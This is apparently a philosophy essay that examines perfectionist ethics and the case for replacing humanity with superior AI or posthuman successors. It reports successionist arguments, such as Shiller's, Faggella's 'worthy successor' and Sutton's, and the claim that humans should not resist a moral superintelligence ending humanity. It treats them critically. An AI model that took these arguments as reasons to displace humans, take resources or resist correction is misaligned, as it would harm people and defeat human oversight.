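# Perfectionist and Non-Welfarist Ethics and the Case for Replacing Humans with Superior Beings

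## What are perfectionist and non-welfarist views of value?

Perfectionism is the view that certain excellences are good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. *Perfectionism* (Hurka 2021) counts Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Marx and Nietzsche among its adherents, and gives its usual goods as knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* includes an example, made famous by John Rawls, in which a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about everything else she could do, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Anyone who thinks her life lacks something even though she gets what she wants has at least some sympathy with perfectionism.

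Perfectionists have mostly written about human excellence, but there is no obvious reason to limit excellence to humans. An artificial being, or a much altered descendant of present people, might know and achieve more than any person ever has. A successor is a being of either kind that would take over humanity's place or resources. According to the replacement argument, successors would realise more of what is good, so resources should go to them rather than to humans. The strength of this argument depends first on what kind of value excellence has, particularly whether it matters only because it improves somebody's life.

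### Welfarism and what it leaves out

Philosophers separate what is good for a person from what makes the world better. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Hedonists think it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it consists in getting what one wants, and objective list theorists think it includes things like knowledge and friendship, whatever one feels about them. None of these theories settles what makes the world better. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, gives two cases in which what makes the world better may not make anyone's life go better. Perhaps some people deserve to be badly off, in which case making their lives worse makes the world better. Perhaps it is good that something beautiful exists even if no one will ever enjoy it.

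Welfarism is the view that how good or bad an outcome is depends only on how well the lives in it go for those who live them. A non-welfarist view is any view on which something besides welfare also makes outcomes better or worse.

Take a great mathematical proof. In the normal run of things it benefits a good many people, since its author is proud of it, other mathematicians enjoy it and engineers may find a use for it. Suppose instead that a computer program with no feelings and no interests of its own finds the proof, that nobody ever reads it, and that the file is later lost. Was the world any better for having contained the proof? A welfarist has to answer no. A non-welfarist can answer yes. (The program is there for a reason. Had a woman found the proof, an objective list theorist might say that the achievement made her life go better for her, even if she took no joy in it, and a welfarist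 could then find some value in the proof after all.)

Many people will side with the welfarist about this case, and Bramble's *Welfarism* explains the view's appeal. To many, it seems that nothing would matter without sentient beings, and welfarism accounts for this simply. Most things that seem plainly good, such as health, pleasure and prosperity, also seem good chiefly because they improve lives. Bramble takes a sharper objection to non-welfarism from the philosopher Simon Keller, which is that any non-welfarist view will sometimes recommend making individuals worse off for the sake of a value that benefits nobody in that case. This can look like fetishism, and the non-welfarist form of the replacement argument is open to the same objection.

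Susan Wolf has argued against welfarism from the abundance of great art. There is more of it than anyone could get through in a lifetime, so if a given painting had been out on loan, a museum visitor would have enjoyed another just as good. Wolf thinks most individual masterpieces therefore bring nobody a net benefit, yet are still valuable. Bramble replies that a work can benefit people in one respect without leaving them better off overall, and that without Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, many people would miss something that no other picture supplies. This seems a fair answer for paintings that people look at. It doesn't help with the lost proof, which has no audience, but the welfarist can simply deny that the proof is valuable.

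Human extinction is harder to dismiss. Bramble imagines a generation that unanimously decides to be the last, although any later people would have lived well. The decision seems very bad, but it is hard to say for whom, because the last generation gets what it wants and the people who would have followed never exist to lose anything.

How welfarists respond depends on which welfarism they hold. Narrow welfarists think that one world can be better than another only if some of the same individuals exist in both. Wide welfarists drop this condition and think a world can be better because those in it are better off, whoever they are. A wide welfarist who adds up well-being across everyone can therefore say that the last generation made things worse. But the same welfarist would also have to rank a world of very happy successors above a world of moderately happy humans, if the two populations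 were the same size and nothing else differed. So rejecting perfectionism does not by itself defeat the case for replacing humans. Perfectionism adds an argument for replacement that does not require the successors to be happier than humans or, on some versions, to feel anything.

"Pure" welfarists count only how well off individuals are, while "impure" welfarists also count whether well-being is equally shared or deserved. Impure welfarists so accept that things can go better without going better for anyone, and Bramble points out that they can also be accused of fetishism. Their extra considerations still concern somebody's well-being, so they give no reason to value the lost proof.

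### Impersonal value and final value

Impersonal value is value that makes the world better without having to be good for anyone. If the lost proof has value, that value is impersonal. Philosophers disagree about whether impersonal value exists, and Theunissen's *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD* sorts them into three camps.

The view at one end of the debate comes from G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate kind of goodness. Hurka (2020) revives the case in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*. Someone might hold that we should promote what is simply good, that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. They would conclude that we should promote only pleasure. They would reach the same conclusion if they skipped the step about individuals and held directly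 that only pleasure is simply good. Any feature that is supposed to make a thing good for you, such as fulfilling your desire, could just as well make it simply good, so Hurka infers that the word "for" adds nothing of substance. Critics think it adds what matters about welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that it is good that I feel pleasure leaves out the special feature of well-being, which is that it is good for individuals.

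Hurka's argument is about concepts, so someone could accept it and still think that pleasure is the only good. But it removes one obstacle to impersonal value, because if all goodness is simple goodness, there is no conceptual reason why it should be found only in lives.

Theunissen places Joseph Raz, Thomas Nagel and Wolf in the middle. They accept that things can be good for people but think the benefit often depends on the thing already being good. On their view, reading an excellent novel is good for you because the novel is good. Theunissen and others at the far end hold that to be good is always to be good for someone. For Theunissen, a reader responds to particular qualities of a work, such as tenderness or restraint, and these make it worth reading without any further property of being simply good. On this account, the lost proof might be excellent in the sense that it would have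 rewarded a reader, but the universe was not better in any additional sense for containing it.

Theunissen also calls this position perfectionist, as a theory of well-being, which is often confused with a non-welfarist theory of value. A perfectionist about welfare can believe that knowledge and achievement are among the best things in a life, whether or not people want them, and still be a welfarist about outcomes, who believes that these goods matter only as parts of lives that go well for those who live them. The non-welfarist replacement argument requires the further claim that some things matter apart from how well lives go for those who live them.

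Final value, a different notion, is the value a thing has for its own sake rather than as a means, whether because of its inner qualities or its history. If pleasure is good for its own sake, it has final value and is also good for someone, whereas the lost proof would have final value that is impersonal. Money is valuable only as a means to what it buys.

The clause about history needs some defence, because Moore and others assumed that anything valuable for its own sake must get that value from its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argue against this in *A Distinction in Value*. A wilderness may be valuable for its own sake because humans have never touched it, and an original painting because the artist made it, even if a copy would look the same. Another of their examples is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One might object that people value the dress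 only as a means to feeling connected with her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how the attitude arose without making the attitude itself instrumental, since someone who idolises Diana does not simply find the dress useful. If they are right, two things can have the same internal properties but differ in final value, which matters when someone proposes to replace one of them.

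### Three kinds of perfectionism

Perfectionists agree that excellence is good but disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) contains the standard classification.

Human-nature perfectionism explains the goods as the development of capacities central to being human. It descends from Aristotle's function argument, which holds that the good for a being depends on its characteristic activity. For humans that activity is the exercise of reason, so the human good lies in exercising reason well, in accordance with the virtues. A well-known weakness of the argument is that a fine specimen of humanity may not be doing what is best for himself. Hurka is the best-known modern defender of the approach. On this kind of theory, knowledge is good because acquiring it develops something that makes us human. The theory is attractive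 because one idea explains the whole list of goods, but it is difficult to find an account of human nature that explains them without also implying that traits nobody admires are good.

Objective-goods perfectionism lists the goods without deriving them from human nature. Rawls described perfectionism as requiring the maximum "achievement of human excellence in art, science and culture", and Derek Parfit described it in terms of "the best things in life". Neither phrase contains a theory of human nature. John Finnis and James Griffin also start from lists of goods. This approach avoids disputes about human nature, but its defenders must explain why some things belong on the list and others do not. Some of them add that certain goods, such as friendship and understanding, may be impossible to rank against each other.

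Nonhumanistic perfectionism holds that some things have value apart from human lives. A canyon or a species might be valuable even if no human had ever existed, and a great achievement in art or science might have value beyond its effects on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this view separately from the two accounts of the human good, although according to its *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, objective-goods perfectionism includes nonhumanistic versions. This overlap is not a problem, because a list of goods can describe what makes human lives excellent or what makes the world better, and some philosophers intend both.

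Of the three views, nonhumanistic perfectionism helps the replacement argument most, because it already locates value outside human lives. A list of objective goods can be extended to successors fairly easily if "knowledge" on the list means anyone's knowledge. Human-nature perfectionism is the least promising, since a being without a human nature cannot perfect one. To support replacement, its defenders would first have to say whether a single scale measures excellence in beings of different kinds. To compare a world of humans with a world of successors, all three views also need an aggregation rule, which combines the excellence of many beings into one value for the whole outcome.

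### The assumption about moral truth

The question of replacement arises here if there are moral truths and a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) finds them and acts on them. Philosophers dispute whether objective moral truths exist, whether greater intelligence would bring knowledge of them, and whether that knowledge would move the system to act. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, defends the "orthogonality thesis", the view that a system's intelligence does not constrain its ultimate goals.

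People who accept the condition often find it reassuring, because if killing off humanity is wrong, a sufficiently intelligent and moral machine will see that. But the reassurance depends on what the moral truths are. Dung notes that the reasoning allows that a superintelligence might end humanity if that were morally best, in which case humans arguably should not resist. Perfectionism is one of the few serious moral traditions that someone might use to argue that ending humanity would be best.

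### Three senses of "favouring" successors

A successor need not be superior to humans, and it may or may not be conscious. If a superintelligence comes to favour successors on perfectionist grounds, it might be doing any of three things.

A perfectionist or non-welfarist view might judge superior beings to be better than humans, but ranking beings or outcomes does not by itself commit anyone to doing anything. For example, a critic can think one novel is better than another without wanting to destroy the worse one.

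The system might assign newly available energy or territory that no human yet uses or needs to successors, because they would do more with it. Humans would keep what they have and lose only what they or their descendants might have gained.

It might instead remove existing humans to make room, by killing them or by taking the land, food or energy they need to live.

Ranking successors above humans supports giving them new resources, or removing humans, only when combined with a further premise about right action. Bramble makes a parallel point about utilitarianism, which adds to welfarism the claim that whether an act is right depends only on how good the resulting world is. A perfectionist who ranks successors highest and accepts this claim has a reason to give them new resources, and may also have a reason to remove humans. A perfectionist who thinks that people have rights which limit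 the pursuit of the good can accept the ranking and give successors the new resources, but still refuse to remove anyone.

Giving successors new resources is not always clearly distinct from removing humans. If successors received every new resource for long enough, they could surround humanity and leave it no room to grow. Humanity could also end without anyone being removed, if its last members chose not to have children, as in Bramble's example. But an argument for favouring superior beings in one way may not support favouring them in another, and much of the alarm about them comes from moving straight from the judgement that they are better to the idea of removing humans.

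## How does the case for replacing humans with superior beings run, and who makes it?

An argument for replacing humans has to derive a claim about who should have the land, energy and materials from a claim about what is good. The version that starts from excellence needs six premises. The question each premise mainly depends on follows it in brackets.

1. Some excellences, such as knowledge, achievement and beauty, are good in themselves. (Can beauty or complexity have value without anyone to experience it?)
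2. It does not matter who bears them. (Do existing humans and their heritage have value that a better replacement would not restore?)
3. They have no human ceiling, so another being could have more of them than any human can. (Is excellence measured on one scale or relative to each kind of being?)
4. Successors could realise more of them per unit of resource than humans do. (Would successors' knowledge and achievements be worth more than ours?)
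5. More excellence is better than less. (How should excellence be added up across many beings?)
6. Resources are limited, so whatever humans use is lost to successors. (Would a superintelligence that values variety or discovery keep humans?)

The conclusion is that resources should go to successors and not to humans. (If superior beings rank higher, may they displace the humans who exist?)

The argument compares humans and their successors per unit of resource because scarcity makes them rivals. If resources were unlimited, both could have all they wanted. Suppose the energy it takes to feed, house and warm one mathematician could instead run ten artificial mathematicians, each exactly as good as she is. On a view that adds up excellence across individuals, the ten would be the better use of the energy, even though none of them is her superior. A single mind far greater than any human might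 be a worse use of energy than humans if running it took as much electricity as a city. The argument therefore does not strictly need superior beings, since beings that need few resources might be enough.

The six premises only rank outcomes, but the conclusion is about what should happen, so the argument also needs a premise about right action.

### Shiller's argument from welfare

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to excellence. Shiller thinks we should replace our species with artificial creatures because their lives could go better than ours.

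The argument assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds, and that they can resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, which might include consciousness, happiness, friendship and creativity. Such creatures could fall in love or enjoy the beauty of a theorem. Shiller admits that artificial consciousness is perhaps the most controversial of these features and only sketches a defence of it. If engineers can reproduce what neurons do, they can probably build a creature that acts as we do, and we would then be under considerable pressure to think that it has experiences too.

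Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy, and left us with ageing bodies, desires we cannot satisfy and a readiness to be cruel to one another. Designers would not need to copy any of this. The assumption looks less safe than it did in 2017. Shiller pictures engineers choosing a mind's traits, but developers now train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of human vices.

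The moral part of the case rests on Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle, that we ought to make later generations much better off if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last clause matters because nearly any large decision about the future affects who will be born. If we burn fossil fuels freely, many of those who suffer from the warming a century later will be people who would never have existed under a stricter policy, so they can't complain that our policy left them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think it wrong to enrich ourselves if doing so harms whoever lives later far more than it benefits us. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle and argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept the principle about benefits.

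Someone might object that we have a duty not to lower people's well-being but no duty to raise it. Shiller replies that if our choices determine who exists, we can do little to lower any particular future person's well-being. We can only choose between different populations with different levels of well-being, so a rule against choosing the lower level is also a rule in favour of choosing the higher. Counting only the harms would also require us to reject many policies that are good on the whole, since most policies with large long-term effects do some harm and some good.

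In a footnote, Shiller considers a subtler way to separate the two duties. Perhaps we must not make the future worse than it is already on course to be, but need not make it better. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, it is not obvious that there is any such baseline for comparison. This seems too quick, because a world in which people go on having human children is a fairly natural default.

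Applied to replacement, the principle resembles one that the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed for human reproduction, that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life out of those they could have. If an artificial child could have a better life than a biological one, Shiller thinks it is morally irrelevant that the child is made of silicon. He argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible, and that the effort, land, energy and raw materials that go into them could sustain artificial creatures with much better lives. Once we can make such creatures, he concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give those resources to them.

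The proposal is less violent than it sounds. Shiller does not defend forcing the change on living people or ask anybody to commit suicide. Humanity could end because one generation chose to have artificial children, or it could shrink gradually over many generations. Since the principle applies only where we would sacrifice little, the last humans would have to live in relative comfort, and Shiller expects them to have each other and their artificial offspring for company. Shiller also leaves open whether we have a duty to replace ourselves. A right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to go on having natural children, and Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

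It is doubtful that the sacrifice would be small. Many people care a great deal that humanity continues after them, and would count its end as a loss however pleasant their own last years were. Shiller compares this attachment to bias in favour of one's own sex or race and asks readers to set it aside. But if getting what we want is part of our well-being, a principle that depends on how much we sacrifice has to take account of what we actually want.

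Shiller considers the objection that imperfection is good for us. A life in which every wish came true at once might be pleasant but empty, and an obstacle may be worth overcoming only if we might fail. Shiller grants much of this but replies that we would be remarkably lucky to have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to handle money badly so that they will value solvency more later. And if some imperfection does improve a life, designers can include as much as is best for the creature, even a gambling problem or a habit of failing at love.

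One objection is that we could perfect ourselves instead. Shiller expects repairing an existing design to be harder than starting afresh. Human traits come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one fault may cause others. Shiller also thought that artificial intelligence was advancing much faster than the treatment of our psychological troubles, and this is even clearer now. Even if medicine caught up, human bodies would still need food and space. This last reply is the strongest because it applies even to humans whose lives are perfect, but it works only if the aim is to create as many good lives as possible with the available resources. If the quality of lives matters but not their number, a planet of perfected humans would be just as good.

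Shiller asks anyone who cannot accept the conclusion to work out which assumption to reject. They might deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. Shiller finds this reasonable but precarious, because it doesn't answer the moral question and better science might undermine it. They might instead claim that humans have some irreplaceable quality, most obviously naturalness, but Shiller thinks it ad hoc to make naturalness a chief virtue. Or they might hold that we owe little to future generations, which Shiller describes as an extreme view that few people hold. Shiller also answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity.

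### What changes when excellence takes the place of welfare

A perfectionist could adapt Shiller's principle and argue that we should greatly increase the knowledge, achievement or beauty in the future if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves.

The adapted argument may rely much less on the philosophy of mind. Shiller's creatures must be able to live good lives, so it matters a great deal whether they would be conscious. If the lost proof has value, unconscious successors might be enough. Shiller considers doubt about whether we could ever recognise a conscious machine a very reasonable ground for scepticism, but that doubt would then make no difference. A perfectionist who thinks knowledge requires a conscious knower, however, would still need the successors to be conscious.

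Successors would not have to be happy or kind either. A tormented, ruthless genius could do very well on a scale that counts only discovery and art, though less well on one that also counts moral virtue, as Hurka's does. This makes the premises easier to satisfy, but the conclusion is harder to like than Shiller's, because Shiller can at least offer a utopia for those who live in it.

The moral principle also loses most of its support. People agree that wrecking the climate for profit is wrong because others would suffer, but far fewer would agree that it is wrong to leave the future with fewer theorems. A perfectionist might argue instead that it would be wrong to burn the world's great paintings for a small gain, even if later generations never learned what they had missed. But that judgement is about things that already exist, and it may not extend to a duty to create more of them. The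 perfectionist does have an advantage in that impersonal value needs no beneficiary, so it makes no difference that our choices change who will exist.

The limit on harm to humans also becomes harder to state. Shiller weighs human well-being against that of our successors, but a perfectionist who also cares about welfare has to say how much human comfort a given amount of knowledge is worth. A perfectionist who cares only about excellence has no reason to count discomfort, except where it makes people achieve less. Any guarantee that extinction would be voluntary and painless would then have to come from a theory of rights rather than the theory of value.

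### Advocates who appeal to value

People in and around the technology industry now defend succession openly, and journalists have begun to call them AI successionists. For Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, where the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants AI to become a "worthy successor", organised the event. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself" (WIRED, 2025, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society).

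According to Samuel, Faggella argues that the flame of consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries this flame but may not be its best carrier. If AI could spread it much further, producing bliss and kinds of moral value we could never imagine, perhaps we should let it. Faggella also speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like the spark of life.

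Of the current advocates, Faggella comes closest to the six premises. On this view it does not matter who carries the flame, its value is not limited to what humans can reach, and spreading it further is better. But Faggella wants more of a mixture of things, including bliss and kinds of value no one has yet imagined. Bliss belongs to welfare, so a wide welfarist could accept that part of the case without being a perfectionist. The unimagined kinds of value might be excellences, but they are hard to use in an argument because we could not tell whether a given successor had produced them. The definition of a worthy successor makes this worse because it relies on what "you" would gladly prefer, and a human preference is an odd test for a being whose merits are supposed to exceed human imagination.

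It is also unclear how much Faggella's successors would take over. *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, a conversation with the philosopher Peter Singer, is part of an interview series that Faggella describes as a search for the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The replacement argument is about who gets the resources, and a being might deserve to govern without deserving the resources. People could live well under a wise ruler that left them their land and energy.

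Google co-founder Larry Page contributed "speciesism", the word that successionists use most often against their critics. According to Vox, Page accused Elon Musk of it in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The story comes from Musk, who has had a long quarrel with Page. He told it again in a podcast interview in December 2026, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu published in translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"). In this account, Musk said at his birthday party that humans must still exist in the future and that machine consciousness alone would not be enough. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which side Page was on.

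The charge of speciesism supports only the premise that it does not matter who bears excellence. Someone who thinks species membership is morally irrelevant may still deny that excellence is good in itself, or that more of it is better. Animal advocates use the word "speciesism" to object to discounting a pig's interests because it is a pig. They would not accept that humans' greater abilities entitle them to take whatever pigs need, and a human can make the same objection to a machine.

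The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked about AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton began by saying that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". This is also a claim about who bears value. The comparison with children is a separate argument, and it supports less than Sutton seems to want. Parents often hope their children will surpass them and accept that they cannot control them forever, but this does not commit them to letting their children kill them.

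One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is quite different from the view that it doesn't matter who bears excellence, because the researcher gives some weight to the successors' history. He would presumably find an equally brilliant civilisation less comforting if it had never learned from human text.

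### Appeals to evolution and inevitability

Some arguments for succession have little to do with excellence. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, describes it to followers as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox explains the view as holding that we should help this process by building advanced AI as fast as possible, even if this harms humanity.

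Even if the universe has such a tendency, that would not make the result good. Evolution also produced parasites and the cruelty that Shiller wants to leave behind. Facts about evolution can still bear on the replacement argument in a more modest way. Shapiro recalls the physicist Max Tegmark's division of life into three kinds: organisms whose genes more or less fix what they do; humans, who can learn; and machines, which could redesign their own hardware and software. If Tegmark is right, there is some reason to think that machines could surpass any human limit, but that would not settle whether they ought to have our resources.

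Musk's statements combine predictions with claims about purpose. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped we were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reproduces the post and the reaction of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

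The post describes a success without saying whether humans are still around to enjoy it. In the December interview, Huxiu reports, Musk said that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans should not step aside for that reason. He argued that humans should remain as a last safeguard, because they are at least well adapted to the Earth and no one yet knows how robust digital minds are. He most likes the future in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after people. In another interview that Huxiu translated, he also suggested that a curious AI would value human civilisation.

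A bootloader has served its purpose once it starts the main system, so the metaphor implies that humanity would have nothing left to want after creating its successors. But nobody made humans for that purpose. Even if we had such a function, performing it well might not be good for us. Critics raise the same objection to Aristotle's argument from the human function to the human good.

Others expect the handover without defending it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and thinks superintelligence is now unstoppable and will rule humanity permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that this one was better than everyone dying. He is predicting a loss of control, which people could survive.

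Inevitability is a poor argument for succession. If successors are certain to take over, nobody needs a reason to bring it about, and if they aren't, its supporters need a different argument. Inevitability is a better reason to care which successors we get. Someone who thought a takeover was coming whatever we did could sensibly want a worthy successor without thinking it good that humans would be replaced.

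### Critics of the idea and of the label

Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, not value from some cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is close to Theunissen's position that to be good is always to be good for someone. If it is correct, the first premise of the impersonal version of the argument is false. The objection does not affect Shiller's argument, which does not rely on impersonal value, because the lives of happy artificial creatures would be valuable to those creatures.

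Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues that ideas can spread because they relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and not only because they help people predict or control things. Many people who build AI think it may be dangerous, but also want to see themselves as good people with a good future ahead. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir removes this conflict by making the builder a hero on the right side of history. Kulveit adds that AI systems may now help spread softer versions of the story, such as talk of partnership or cosmic evolution, when they persuade users that AI systems deserve moral consideration.

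An explanation of this kind cannot show that a belief is false. A critic could equally say that people believe in catastrophic risk from AI because they enjoy having a momentous secret. Kulveit answers that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and will tend to find them for whichever position suits them. Kulveit also believes that almost no philosophers endorse the popular forms of successionism. This is a good reason to distrust an engineer's confidence that the universe wants us to build faster, but a weaker reason to distrust Shiller, a philosopher who derives the case for replacement from principles that many people accepted before they heard of the conclusion.

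*"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the label leaves too many people out. Torres distinguishes those who want to build separate AI heirs that displace us from those who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Many in the second group reject AI successionism, but Torres thinks that most of them also expect posthumans to replace our biological species. Readers who hear only about AI successionists may therefore assume that everyone else in Silicon Valley is on humanity's side.

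Under the replacement argument, transformed humans and separate machines are both successors. If it does not matter who bears excellence, the only reason to prefer one to the other is how much it achieves with the resources it uses. The difference could matter a great deal to anyone who cares about human continuity. The possibility of transforming humans also exposes a weakness in Shiller's reply to those who would rather perfect humanity than replace it. An uploaded mind would not need farmland, as human bodies do, and might use no more resources than an artificial creature with the same abilities.

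Torres also separates a "replacement view", on which posthumans should take our place, from a "coexistence view", on which posthumans should exist but ordinary humans should survive alongside them. Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible in practice, and predicts that posthumans would run everything and that ordinary humans, useless to them but still consuming finite resources, would soon die out. This prediction may be a sound warning about what people who talk only of enhancement are risking, but it does not show that they want humans to die out. It also depends on what posthumans would value. Torres expects their reasoning to be much like the replacement argument, but if they respected the rights of weaker beings, or valued humans for something other than usefulness, they would have a reason to leave us the resources we need.

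## Is excellence measured on one scale or relative to each kind of being?

Some perfectionists think it matters who bears the good because what counts as excellence may depend on what kind of being you are. Successionists call it speciesism to think the bearer matters, but this reason doesn't involve favoring our own species. A four-minute mile is superb for a human runner and slow for a horse. If proofs and discoveries are judged the same way, a successor's greatest feats might be no more excellent for a successor than ours are for us.

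On a kind-relative reading, a being achieves excellence by developing the nature of its own kind, while on a common-scale reading, one measure applies to every being. Whether human-nature perfectionism is kind-relative depends on what human nature consists in, though it seems kind-relative because it derives goods like knowledge from human nature.

### Hurka's theory of human nature

In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein divides theories like Hurka's into three parts. They begin with the principle that it is good to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature. They then need an account of which capacities are central and an account of what developing and exercising them requires.

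Being unique to humans seems a poor test of which capacities are central to human nature. Hurka (2022) points out in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista* that many of the things that set us apart, such as making fire, are morally trivial. The philosopher Guy Fletcher adds that, on this test, if no capacity turned out to be unique to humans, there would be no human nature at all. Artificial intelligence makes the problem more pressing. If reasoning belonged to human nature only because nothing else could reason, it would drop out of our nature once someone built a reasoning machine, and it is very hard to believe that reasoning well would then stop being part of the human good.

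Hurka looks instead for essential properties, which humans could not lack and still be human. He counts only those that humans have as living things, which leaves out properties we share with stones, such as taking up space. To find a thing's essential properties, we ask which of its properties explain the others. The atomic structure of gold is essential to gold because it explains its colour and weight. Hurka notes that many perfectionists similarly regard a property as essential to humans if it is central to explaining human behaviour.

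Rationality does well on this test. Most of what people do can be explained by what they believe and want, as when a woman carries an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Theoretical rationality is the capacity to form beliefs for reasons, and practical rationality is the capacity to form aims and act on them. Gilabert explains in *Perfectionism and Dignity* that Hurka's account of our nature combines both with certain physical capacities.

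These claims about human nature must be factual. If "human nature" meant whatever in us is worth developing, the theory would amount to the claim that it is good to develop what is good to develop. Relying on facts is also risky, because species change gradually and their members vary, so there may be no trait that every human must have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, evolutionary biology raises serious problems for the traditional idea.

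Hurka interprets a high degree of theoretical rationality as having many true, justified beliefs that are related in complex ways, which he offers as the most valuable of several plausible interpretations. On this view, someone who understands a theory of physics and sees how it explains a thousand observations does better than someone who has memorised a thousand telephone numbers. Nietzsche provides a possible measure of practical rationality. As Hurka reads him, he rates people's goals by how far they extend, especially in time, and by how well they fit together.

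Von Kriegstein objects that exercising a capacity well does not guarantee success. A scientist with misleading evidence may reason perfectly and still form a false belief. Hurka's theory therefore seems to value skilful reasoning and not knowledge itself. If so, a successor would count as more excellent if it reasoned better than we do, but not if it knew more only because it had better telescopes.

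Although the theory is about human nature, none of these measures of development refers to humans, and they would fit almost any reasoner. They also have no obvious upper limit. A successor could hold far more beliefs than we do, connect them in more complicated ways and pursue plans that take ten thousand years.

### Human nature or rational nature?

*Consequentialist Perfectionism* (Haji, 1996) summarises Hurka's fundamental moral principle as requiring us to develop human nature as fully as we can in every human being, whenever they live. Taken literally, this means that even a successor's brilliant theorem is not an instance of the good, because it does not develop anybody's human nature. The principle does not support replacing humanity, whether it covers everything of value or only the human part. In the first case, a world of successors would be worthless, and replacement would be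 a catastrophe. In the second, the principle implies nothing about the value of successors.

If the principle is taken literally, it also matters who counts as human. Torres mentions people who hope to become posthuman by uploading their minds to computers. An uploaded mind might keep its rationality but would lose the physical capacities that Hurka includes in our essence. It might therefore not be human, in which case its achievements would count for no more than those of any other machine.

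This looks parochial. Philosophers on another planet could adopt a principle that mentioned only their own species, and it is hard to see why ours would be right and theirs wrong. To avoid this, a perfectionist can generalise the principle in two ways.

On one view, every being's good lies in developing its own nature. Suppose we could score intellectual development. A mouse reaches 2 points, the most any mouse could. A human reaches 60 of a possible 100, and a successor 300 of a possible 1,000. If excellence is the proportion of its own potential that a being achieves, the mouse comes first with 100 per cent, the human second with 60 and the successor last with 30.

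The other is to hold that developing human nature is good because ours is a rational nature. Successors that reason also have a rational nature, so their points count as ours do, and the order is reversed. Hurka finds an even more inclusive theory in Nietzsche, for whom the will to power is the essence of everything that exists. A human's will to power is stronger than a mollusc's, which is stronger than a stone's. Hegel also thought that all things express a single spirit, some more adequately than others. Theories like these rank humans on the same scale as everything else, and any being could rank highest.

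Hurka's method gives some support to the common-scale reading. A perfectionist who accepts that our central capacities need not be unique to us can't easily claim that reasoning is valuable only when humans do it. But two kinds of being can share a capacity without sharing a nature. Humans and greyhounds can both run, yet we don't judge a human sprinter by greyhound standards. Humans are mortal, have bodies and have a limited number of friends, so using human reason well might involve something other than reasoning as much as possible.

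Many people will also dislike what the common scale implies about humans. If greater powers of reason make a successor more excellent than us, they also make a gifted mathematician more excellent in that respect than most of her neighbours, and people with severe cognitive disabilities rank very low. A perfectionist can accept this ranking and deny that it affects what we owe to anyone. *Humanism* (2019), for instance, defends a view on which being human is ethically relevant and people born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth.

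### Is "human" the right category?

The same woman may be a human, a primate, a philosopher and a baseball fan. If the good for each being is to flourish as the kind of thing it is, perfectionists have to decide which kind matters. According to a 2024 refinement of perfectionism motivated by this problem, "human" is the wrong choice.

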